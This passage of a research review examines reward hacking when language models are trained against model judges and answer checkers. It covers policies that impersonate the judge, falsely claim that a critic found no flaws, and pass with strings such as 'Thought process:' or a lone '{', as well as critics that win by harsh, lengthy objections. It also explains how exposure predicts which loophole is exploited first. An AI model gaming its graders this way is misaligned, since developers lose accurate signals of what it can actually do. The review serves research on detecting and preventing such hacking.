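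The subtraction changes the average update, which is probably why it works, although Rezaei Ravari and colleagues describe it as a way to reduce noise that leaves the average unchanged. A bonus that goes to every wrong response makes wrong responses in general more likely, and the subtraction removes that effect. When a whole group is wrong, though, training still favours the errors that score best, as it did with the tutor's weighted sum. Both PROGRS and VeriGate had answers for every problem, so neither shows how few would be enough.

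These methods limit the influence of process scores because a learned model produces them and can be wrong. When a program can compute reliable step scores, they can safely make up most of the reward. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generated arithmetic problems from known chains of calculations, which let them check every step exactly. Basing 80% of the reward on the steps and 20% on the answer raised success on harder problems by 4 to 5 percentage points. A solution counted as a success only if both its steps and its answer were right.

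Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) found in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* that giving the answer more weight in the reward could lower accuracy. They trained a very small model on school-level word problems and scored its steps against written solutions. It solved 63.7% of the test problems when only the steps counted, 57.4% when steps and answers counted equally, and 53.8% when only the answer counted. But the model rewarded only for its steps wrote too many of them, and just 22% of its solutions to 45 sample problems were logically valid. Basing a tenth of the reward on the answer raised this to 60% and lowered accuracy only slightly, to 61.1%.

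## Mathematics graded by a weaker model that has no answer key

VeriGate and PROGRS both used problems with known answers. Developers without answers often train on the verdicts of a judge model, which reads each solution and decides whether it looks right. This is usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They used a judge less capable than the policy because they expect developers to use each generation of models to grade the next. The problems had known answers, but the researchers kept them out of the reward and used them only to measure what the policy had learned.

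### The same policy with three sources of reward

The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The problems resembled those in the AIME competition. Half were used for training and half were held out for validation. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems. The policy's accuracy started slightly below the judge's and soon passed it.

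In the simplest runs, the judge read the question and solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of votes in favour, so a solution with six votes earned 0.75. In another run, an answer check replaced the judge.

The remaining runs added a critic, following a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei known as debate. The critic read the solution and wrote a short objection, and the judge read both before voting. If the solution earned a reward of r, the critic earned 1 − r. One model wrote both the solutions and the objections, under different prompts, and was trained in both roles. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that a developer would discard the critic after training and keep only the solutions. On this view, even a critic that lies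 is acceptable, as long as it makes the policy write better solutions.

### Measuring whether the judge can still tell right from wrong

When a judge supplies the reward, a rising reward may mean that the policy is solving more problems or that it is fooling the judge more often. Kenton and colleagues separate the two by comparing the judge's verdicts with the answer key. They use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts carry no information and −1 if every verdict is wrong:

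MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of correct answers it rejects. The table gives invented counts for 100 solutions, 70 of which are correct.

| State of the judge | TP | FN | FP | TN | Correct verdicts | MCC |
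|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 | 7 | 6 | 24 | 87% | 0.69 |
| The policy has learned to fool it | 68 | 2 | 27 | 3 | 71% | 0.15 |
| The critic has learned to fool it | 10 | 60 | 1 | 29 | 39% | 0.16 |

In the second row, the policy solves no more problems than before, but the judge accepts 95% of its solutions instead of 69%. Most verdicts are still correct because most solutions are correct, but the MCC drops sharply. The MCC also drops in the third row, where the judge instead errs by rejecting correct solutions.

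Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking. But the MCC also depends on the share of solutions that are right, so it can fall just because the policy has improved. For example, a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has an MCC of 0.70 if half the solutions are right and 0.56 if 90% are. The MCC is therefore best read alongside the policy's accuracy.

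### Accuracy at the peak and afterwards

| Source of reward | Peak validation accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge with a trained critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Answer check | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic recovered about 45% of the difference between the judge alone and the answer check, which is only two percentage points. The comparison is also less certain than Kenton and colleagues' 99.9% probability suggests. They acknowledge that their calculation treats several responses to the same problem as independent. The result for the answer check also comes from a single run.

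The difference after the peak matters more. With the judge alone, the MCC fell along with accuracy, so the policy's improvement can't explain the fall in MCC. As with Cheng and colleagues' process rewards, a developer without answers couldn't have identified the best version, so 72.6% overstates how well this setup would do in practice. With the critic, training past the peak reduced accuracy only slightly.

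With no critic to contradict it, the policy learned to write comments as if it were the judge or an imaginary critic. Such comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, a boss adds nine letters to a pile in order during the day, and a secretary always types the top one. A colleague knows only that the secretary typed letter 8 before lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The correct answer is 704. The policy answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 was still to come and that the secretary would type it first. It missed the cases where the secretary had already typed letter 9 before lunch or where the letter arrives partway through the afternoon. The policy also wrote that the critic could find no flaws,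 although this run had no critic, and predicted an "easy win". The judge repeated the policy's argument and accepted the answer.

A real critic could break this pattern. In a problem about minimising an expression, the policy used a boundary value without checking whether any positive numbers could reach it. The critic pointed out that none could, and the judge rejected the solution. In another case, the critic wrongly objected that a correct solution contradicted itself, but the judge worked through the algebra and accepted the solution.

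### Why the critic needed a word limit

Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and penalised it for writing more. In early experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed.

Even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution. Its default prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it got no reward for doing so and rarely did late in training. The reward also overrode a prompt that told the policy to give wrong answers. Accuracy started much lower under that prompt but recovered to a similar peak.

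A word limit may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error. But a separate experiment suggests that the critic's ability to find errors isn't the main obstacle. Kenton and colleagues trained critics on true labels while keeping the solver fixed. A critic rewarded for the accuracy of its own verdicts learned to classify solutions well, but one rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change.

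Weakening the judge made the critic more useful. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its assessment to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The policy then fooled it faster. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the policy reply to the critic slowed it further, bringing accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and a critic. Replies had made no difference with the normal judge. The exchanges were poor, however. The critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the policy answered in capital letters.

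### Why the answer check generalised less well

The answer check had one apparent disadvantage. The policy's reward on training problems exceeded its reward on validation problems by much more than it did with a judge. Training on only a fifth of the problems widened this gap.

Kenton and colleagues don't fully understand the difference, but they suggest that mathematical skills are partly specific to a question, while a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question. A policy that has learned to impersonate the judge can do so on problems it has never seen. Developers usually look for a large gap as a sign of overfitting, but a policy that exploits its judge may not show one, so the small gap under a judge is not reassuring. Kenton and colleagues also warn that a few exploitable problems may be enough to teach the policy a trick that it then uses everywhere.

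### Self-play with a hidden answer check

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, went further and had a model grade itself. In each of two rounds, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and judged them without seeing the answer key. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou used the key only to check the results.

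To leave room for errors, Zhou also required the policy to answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. On average over three runs, the share of test answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. A developer who looked only at the judge's verdicts would have concluded that the policy could solve nearly all the problems.

The policy made about as many mistakes as before, but it presented them more convincingly. The newly accepted errors were shorter on average than the earlier ones, so length didn't explain why the judge accepted them. When Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the answer key, the judge overrated the policy about as much as before, and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points.

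A small hidden check was enough to detect the failure. Several of Zhou's measurements used only 128 questions, which gives a standard error of about 4 points on accuracy, but the gap between acceptance and accuracy was about 61 points. Detecting a failure of this size takes far fewer answers than correcting the reward would.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of such an error from similar training with a separate judge. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and a judge several times the policy's size accepted the answer.

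### Would other judges catch the errors?

Zhou gave the policy's wrong answers from before and after self-play to other judges. The table shows how many they accepted in one of the three runs, the one with the mildest effect on the panel.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
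| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel: Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

The panel rejected only slightly more answers than Llama did alone. If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers. Zhou argues that the judges all respond to the same signs of plausibility, so when an answer becomes more plausible, each judge is more likely to accept it, whatever rule combines their votes.

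Training against the panel raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. A panel of several judges may therefore still not provide an independent check.

Wang found less transfer. Errors that fooled a Qwen judge with 1.5 billion parameters hardly fooled a Llama judge, although errors that fooled larger Qwen judges partly transferred to it. Three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, ended up accepting 47%, 76% and 89% of the same small policy's wrong answers. A judge's initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was a better predictor of how badly it would fail than the difference in capability between judge and policy, though Wang had too few combinations to separate the two predictors statistically.

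### How large the gap can become

Zhou derives a limit on the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy. Let a be accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers that it rejects. The pass rate is a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f, so the gap is

gap = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a

The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, and a policy that rarely makes mistakes leaves little to overrate. Zhou compared the limit with measurements in several settings:

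| Setting | Accuracy before self-play | Limit on the gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 21% | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Harder variants of GSM8K, reasoning allowed | 84% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | 89% | 0.11 | −0.04 |

The bound can't be violated, because no judge can accept more than 100% of answers, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The measurements test whether training pushes the gap close to the bound, and they show that it did when accuracy was low.

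The limits in the table also assume that accuracy stays at its starting level. In Wang's runs with the smallest OLMo judge, accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge came to accept nearly every answer. The starting accuracy implied a limit of 0.67, but the gap reached 0.98. High starting accuracy therefore protects a policy only if accuracy doesn't fall during training.

### Making the judge answer first

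Changing the judge's procedure had a much larger effect than adding judges. When Zhou told the judge to solve each problem itself and reject the policy's answer if unsure, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing answers, with the policy's solution still in view, it accepted only 1.2%. Both tests used the same judge weights and the same solutions. Under the first instruction, the judge had apparently followed the policy's reasoning and treated this as checking. Kenton and colleagues also saw their judge retrace the policy's steps.

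In a stricter version, the judge solves the problem without seeing the policy's solution, and its verdict depends only on whether the two answers match. It can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake independently, so the share of wrong answers it accepts can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. The 71.9% is far above this limit, which is evidence that the judge's supposed solutions had depended on the policy's.

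This stricter version also worked as a training reward. Across three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. In two rounds, the change prevented reward hacking, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed roughly flat.

### Can a committed judge replace an answer key?

Zhou's test was unusually favourable to a committed judge, which must settle on its own answer before grading. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as a judge but only about 20% as a policy, because Zhou restricted its reasoning in that role. The judge's own answers were therefore nearly as accurate as an answer key.

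On programming problems, Zhou did no training and instead selected the program the judge rated highest out of 16. Having an 8B judge commit to its own solution reduced the gap between its verdicts and the unit tests from 0.38 to 0.23, but for a 1.7B judge, whose solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, express the difficulty in a formula. Let c be the probability that the judge's own answer is right, and ρ the probability that its answer matches a wrong answer it is grading. The probability that it ranks a right answer above a wrong one, counting ties as half, is

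½(1 + c − ρ)

Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve about two thirds of the problems. If its answer matched the policy's wrong answers 5% of the time, this probability would be 81%. If the two models shared so many mistakes that the judge matched half of the policy's wrong answers, it would be 58%, only slightly better than chance. Models with similar training data are especially likely to share mistakes. The formula assumes that the model being graded does not influence the judge's answer, so it fits a committed judge better than an ordinary one.

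A committed judge may also lose the advantage that checking a solution can be easier than finding it. Kenton and colleagues' ordinary judge, helped by a critic, trained a policy that solved 74.7% of the problems, while the judge itself could solve only 66.7%. If the judge had rewarded only answers that matched its own, it would have taught the policy its own mistakes wherever its eight attempts tended to agree on the same wrong answer. Where its wrong answers varied, the right answer could still have received the most votes. Nobody has yet tried this in their setup, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

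A committed judge is a reasonable substitute for an answer key on tasks with short answers that the judge can usually solve. It is less useful when the policy has become more capable than the judge, or for essays, which have no single answer to match. A judge that is given the reference answer doesn't need to solve the problem itself, but this only works when someone already has that answer.

### Can a critic replace it?

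A critic can help a judge that can't solve the problem itself, but only if the judge checks the critic's claims. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics, without training them, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The critic helped in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, lowering the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three, the critic could recognise errors better than the judge, and the judge checked its claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge checked less once it had an objection to read. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

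It is less clear whether the critic has to train alongside the policy. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by sampling many solutions and critiques and selecting the most successful ones. On programming problems and formal proofs, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest could lower accuracy, and adding a critic corrected this. Choosing the strongest critiques instead of ordinary ones brought no significant gain. In preliminary training runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, fixed critics did no better than the judge alone. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning, unlike selection among existing solutions, can teach a policy a trick that works on every problem, and a fixed critic can't adapt to it.

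In a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, another team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on MATH problems with a weaker judge and a critic. The policy's solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack them harshly whether or not they were right, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. With two turns, the critic agreed with a solution at first and then denounced it in its final statement, when the policy could no longer reply. Judge hacking therefore grew worse under debate.

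Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the other team's easier problems, most of which the policy could solve before training. They think this is why the other team limited reasoning to 768 tokens. The two results also conflict less than they seem, since Kenton and colleagues' own critic dominated until they gave it a word limit. Accuracy can rise despite an unfair critic if the critic shifts the scores of right and wrong solutions about equally, as a uniformly lenient grader would. A developer can't rely on this, because the runs without a word limit collapsed.

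A critic therefore cannot yet replace an answer key. It recovered less than half of the key's advantage, and only after Kenton and colleagues had adjusted the game on problems where they could measure accuracy. On a task without known answers, a developer could still notice a critic that wins almost every exchange, but a policy that fools the judge is harder to notice because its rising reward looks like progress.

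## Language models as answer checkers, and the loopholes that training finds

Developers often use a language model to decide whether a response matches the answer key. The model reads the question, the key and the response and replies yes or no. The policy being trained can't change the key, but it can earn reward by learning to write text that the checking model accepts even though it contains no correct answer.

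### Why developers don't rely on rules alone

A program with fixed rules is harder to fool, but it rejects many correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used programs on solutions to problems from four mathematics collections. At least about 99% of the answers each program accepted were correct, but the programs accepted only 78% to 95% of the correct answers, depending on the program and the collection. In one case, the rules rejected 45° because the answer key gave the angle as π/4. On questions from subjects such as physics and finance, the programs accepted between 35% and 58% of correct answers.

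Such mistakes leave some correct answers unrewarded but don't reward wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of imperfect checkers and concludes that how often an error occurs matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger it. In one experiment it describes, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the policy still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a policy can learn despite random errors as long as the checker accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones.

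A language model's errors are more dangerous because they depend on what the policy writes. Huang and colleagues tried to limit this risk with a hybrid checker, in which a program checks each answer first and a model checks only those the program rejects. The hybrid accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers than the program alone, and about 98% of the answers it accepted were correct.

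### Strings that pass without an answer

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that a language model judge can pass responses that contain no answer, even when it has the reference answers. They discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and many consisted only of an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, passed as correct.

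Zhao and colleagues then submitted ten strings of this kind, including a blank space and a colon, as answers to every problem in five datasets. The table shows how often different judges accepted them despite having the reference answer.

| Judge | Average acceptance | Highest for one string on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
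| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B, trained to resist such strings | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones vary in which strings they accept. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested 14 kinds of string on two recent Qwen models. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of them on at most 1.5% of problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected nearly all of them but accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of problems.

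Larger judges were not reliably safer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest ones sometimes solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the policy's. Leaving the question out of the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, which supports this explanation. On a set of open-ended questions, however, acceptance fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is incomplete.

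More reasoning didn't reliably make judges harder to fool either. When Zhao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts, its average false acceptance rate rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Zhou's judge became much harder to fool when it had to write down its own answer first, but this works only if the judge then compares that answer with the policy's.

Master-RM-7B's resistance comes from extra training examples. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong, and trained the judge on them alongside 160,000 ordinary examples. The judge agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did, but they didn't train a policy against it. Gupta and Joshi describe a later experiment in which policies were trained against a judge hardened by training on strings that had fooled it. Hardening reduced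 the average number of accepted errors per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. A new search still found strings that hardened judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

### A more accurate checker and a worse policy

Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B against several hybrid checkers. One used a small DeepSeek model without further training, and another used a version they had fine-tuned on about 20,000 sound judgements. Among answers that the rules had rejected, the fine-tuned model recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were right, up from 68%.

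The table shows test accuracy for the best saved version from each run. The first two columns are averages over six mathematics tests, and the last is accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Checker | Trained on DeepScaleR (mathematics) | Trained on Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | Trained on WebInstruct-Verified (mixed subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 41.0% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
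| Rules only | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Rules, then the small DeepSeek model | 57.3% | – | – |
| Rules, then General-Verifier | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |
| Rules, then the fine-tuned DeepSeek model | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |

Adding a model checker to the rules helped until the policy learned to fool it. On DeepScaleR, the reward from the fine-tuned checker jumped after about 450 steps, while accuracy collapsed. The policy had started to answer with a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish. The rules rejected these answers, but that didn't help because rejected answers went to the model checker.

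Huang and colleagues measured true reward with GPT-4o, which can also mistakenly accept trivial strings as correct. But GPT-4o's ratings of the responses fell as the training reward rose, and accuracy on the separate tests fell too, so the policy had clearly become worse.

Fine-tuning may not be the only reason the more accurate checker failed. Its prompt included the question, while the untrained model's did not, and Zhao and colleagues found that including the question makes some judges easier to fool.

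A discriminative checker, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, did much better. Huang and colleagues trained a policy against one called xVerify-3B-Ia for 550 steps, and the reward never differed from GPT-4o's by more than 0.004. They suggest that such a checker is safer because it has no chain of reasoning for the policy to steer.

They also tested the checkers directly with 13 kinds of empty or manipulative answer. The untrained DeepSeek model accepted 24% of answers made of empty symbols, not far below the fine-tuned model's 30%, yet the policy never exploited this weakness. Knowing which strings a checker accepts is therefore not enough to predict what a policy will learn to exploit during training.

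### Predicting the first loophole

Lyu and colleagues propose that a second number is missing, namely how often the policy produces each string before training. A string can earn reward only if the policy writes it and the checker accepts it. They combine the two in a measure called exposure:

exposure = N × p × FPR

N is the number of responses in a training step. The propensity p is the share of the starting policy's responses that consist of the string. The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of problems on which the checker wrongly accepts the string. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewards the string earns per step at the start of training.

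For example, one policy answered 2.13% of problems by boasting that it had used "advanced algorithms" and that its answer was correct. The checker accepted this on 61% of problems. With 256 responses per step, the exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.33. In 0.59% of responses, the policy claimed that a proof of its answer would follow. The checker accepted this more often, on 90% of problems, but the exposure was only 1.35, and training exploited the boast first.

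The table shows this run and two others. Lyu and colleagues chose each pair of strings so that exposure would disagree with either the false-positive rate or the propensity.

| Checker | String | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | When exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Boast about algorithms | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Step 60 |
| | Promise of a proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
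| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Step 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | Step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Promise of a proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 60 |
| | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

In all six runs of this kind, the policy first exploited the string with the higher exposure.

The main experiment had 36 runs with seven checkers and 14 kinds of string. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which almost never produced these strings by itself. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the strings. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the shares rotated between three starting policies, so the same checker was tested with policies that tended to produce different strings. Three of the runs were controls that used a policy without planted strings.

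Each run lasted 300 steps, with the checker as the only source of reward. A hidden program compared the answers with the answer key. Lyu and colleagues measured the share of test responses that used a given string, were wrong and passed the checker. They counted the string as exploited when this share had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests.

In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the first string exploited had the highest exposure. It also had the highest false-positive rate in 6 of these runs and the highest propensity in 2, but in 5 runs it ranked first on neither. The 12 runs came from only three starting policies, so they are less independent than they look, but the six runs with pairs of strings each used a new starting policy.

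The false-positive rate predicts whether a string will be exploited at all nearly as well as exposure does. Given one exploited and one unexploited string, exposure ranks the exploited one higher 97% of the time, the false-positive rate 94% of the time, and a checker's accuracy on ordinary answers 38% of the time, which is worse than chance.

These results help explain the puzzling result in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Lyu and colleagues trained the same three policies against both DeepSeek checkers on hard problems. The fine-tuned checker was more accurate on ordinary answers, but it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the untrained checker. All three policies exploited the fine-tuned checker. The untrained checker was exploited only in the run where the highest exposure passed 1.92, which was the lowest exposure at which a policy exploited any string in the main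 experiment.

Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation begins. In the main experiment, the number of steps before it began was close to 280 divided by the exposure, as expected if a string must be rewarded a certain number of times before the model adopts it.

It does not predict that a second string with a higher false-positive rate would later replace the first, as happened in several runs. Once nearly every response uses the first string, the group's average reward approaches that string's acceptance rate, so only a string that the checker accepts more often has a positive average advantage.

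Blocking one loophole may therefore delay exploitation only briefly. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the first string the policy had exploited. The policy exploited another string only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues trained separately on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. The policy exploited the checker in 12 runs, all on hard problems. In 7 of 12 matched pairs, it exploited the checker on hard problems but not on easy ones. On easy problems, even strings with exposures as high as 9.4 didn't spread.

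Much of the difference arises because GRPO gives rare successes the largest advantages, as in Li and colleagues' experiment. Suppose a string earns the only reward in a group of eight. The average reward is 0.125, and the standard deviation is 0.354 if one divides by seven instead of eight when averaging the squared deviations, as Lyu and colleagues do. The advantage is

(1 − 0.125) / 0.354 ≈ 2.47

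If six other responses are correct and also earn a reward, the string's advantage is only 0.35, a seventh as much. For a group in which the checker accepts a share q of the responses, the general formula is

A = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

Early in training, the vulnerable checkers accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems and nearly two thirds of responses to easy ones. A rewarded string therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. Without the division by the standard deviation, which Dr. GRPO omits, its advantage would still be about twice as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

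Training on easy problems also discourages unreliable strings. On average, training reinforces a string only if the checker accepts it more often than the policy's other responses. A string that passes 61% of the time has a large advantage when other responses pass 20% of the time, but a slight disadvantage when they pass 64%.

The hard problems also came from a different mix of sources, and Lyu and colleagues didn't repeat the training with problems from a single source. The runs were short, and a string that passes 90% of the time still has an advantage on easy problems, so it might spread in longer training. Developers can't simply avoid hard problems, because a policy learns little from problems it already solves.

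### Loopholes that nobody planted

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the strings because only 19 of 174,760 responses from their original policy contained any of them. When they did not plant them, the policy exploited no loopholes in 300 steps. The experiment therefore shows which loophole a policy exploits when it already uses several, but gives little evidence of how often an ordinary policy discovers one. It also covers only one policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, on problems with whole-number answers.

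Policies in other experiments, including those trained by Zhao and Huang and their colleagues, found loopholes unaided. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes one of 16 training runs in which Qwen3-4B was trained to answer factual questions while GPT-4o compared its answers to the key. After about 400 steps, the model's scores suddenly rose. On 150 questions from a separate test, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of its answers, but only 6.7% contained the right one.

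The policy had added headings, bullet points and invented sections called "Key context". Su gave other models' answers similar formatting without changing their content, and GPT-4o accepted 7 to 13 percentage points more of them. Su then switched to a five-line prompt and saw no hacking in many further runs. That is encouraging but not conclusive, since the original prompt had failed in only one of 16 runs.

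An agent in *Gaia2* (2026) found a different trick, which was to insert increasingly complex code into text that a judge was supposed to compare with a reference. The judge began to accept wrong results, and adding a check on style stopped this. Neither trick was among Lyu and colleagues' 14 kinds of string. A developer can calculate a judge's exposure only to tricks that somebody has already thought of.

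The number of problems on which a trick works may also matter. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) varies how many of 64 problems have the same wrong answer marked correct, while keeping the overall false-positive rate fixed. It finds that sharing an answer across problems can either suppress or amplify hacking.

Some imperfect judges cause no harm in training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against seven flawed checkers while an exact checker scored every response. One of the seven, a language-model judge, was harmless because it still ranked better responses above worse ones despite its errors.

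### Making the policy less likely to exploit a judge

Gradient regularisation tries to prevent exploitation without a new check. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the idea that similar responses should usually deserve similar rewards. If a small change in the policy makes a large difference to the judge's score, the judge may be responding to something irrelevant, such as an unusual tag. Training therefore maximises

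J − γ‖∇J‖²

Here J is the expected reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the reward. Unlike a KL penalty, it doesn't keep the policy close to its starting point.

Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, using either a rule-based check or a small Qwen2.5 judge that could see the true answer. Before training, the models solved 3.0% and 37.5% of the test problems. The table shows their accuracy afterwards.

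| Correctness reward and size of policy | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, 0.5 billion parameters | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rules, 1.5 billion parameters | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the smaller policy learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Gradient regularisation prevented most of the damage, but combining it with a judge still gave worse results than using the rule-based check without any penalty. When rules can reliably extract the answers, as with GSM8K's numbers, replacing the judge helps more than restraining the policy with a penalty. The results for the larger policy also come from single runs.

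Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour a flat region where the judge is wrong. They know of no reward with this flaw, but Zhao and colleagues' strings look like a plausible example. If a policy answers every problem with "Thought process:" and the judge accepts it nearly every time, small changes to the policy hardly affect its reward. The penalty might make this state harder to reach, but it wouldn't push the policy out of it. This fits Moya and colleagues' proof that a penalty on the gradient can't guarantee correctness.

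### When a model-read answer key is independent

Even with an independent answer key, the verdict is not independent if the policy's wording can sway the model that checks its answer. Developers can reduce this influence by controlling what the checker sees. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, when the policy marked its final answer in the required way, a program passed only that answer to the checker. Otherwise, the program passed on the last 1,000 characters of the response, which is how the planted strings reached the checker. Because every correct answer was a whole number, the program could have rejected anything else and then compared the numbers without using a model.

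Developers have less room to do this when answers are in words or complicated formulas, so the choice of model matters more. Lyu and colleagues' smaller version of xVerify accepted each planted string on at most 0.4% of problems, and the policy did not exploit it in any of its six runs. Such a checker is close to independent for the strings they tested.

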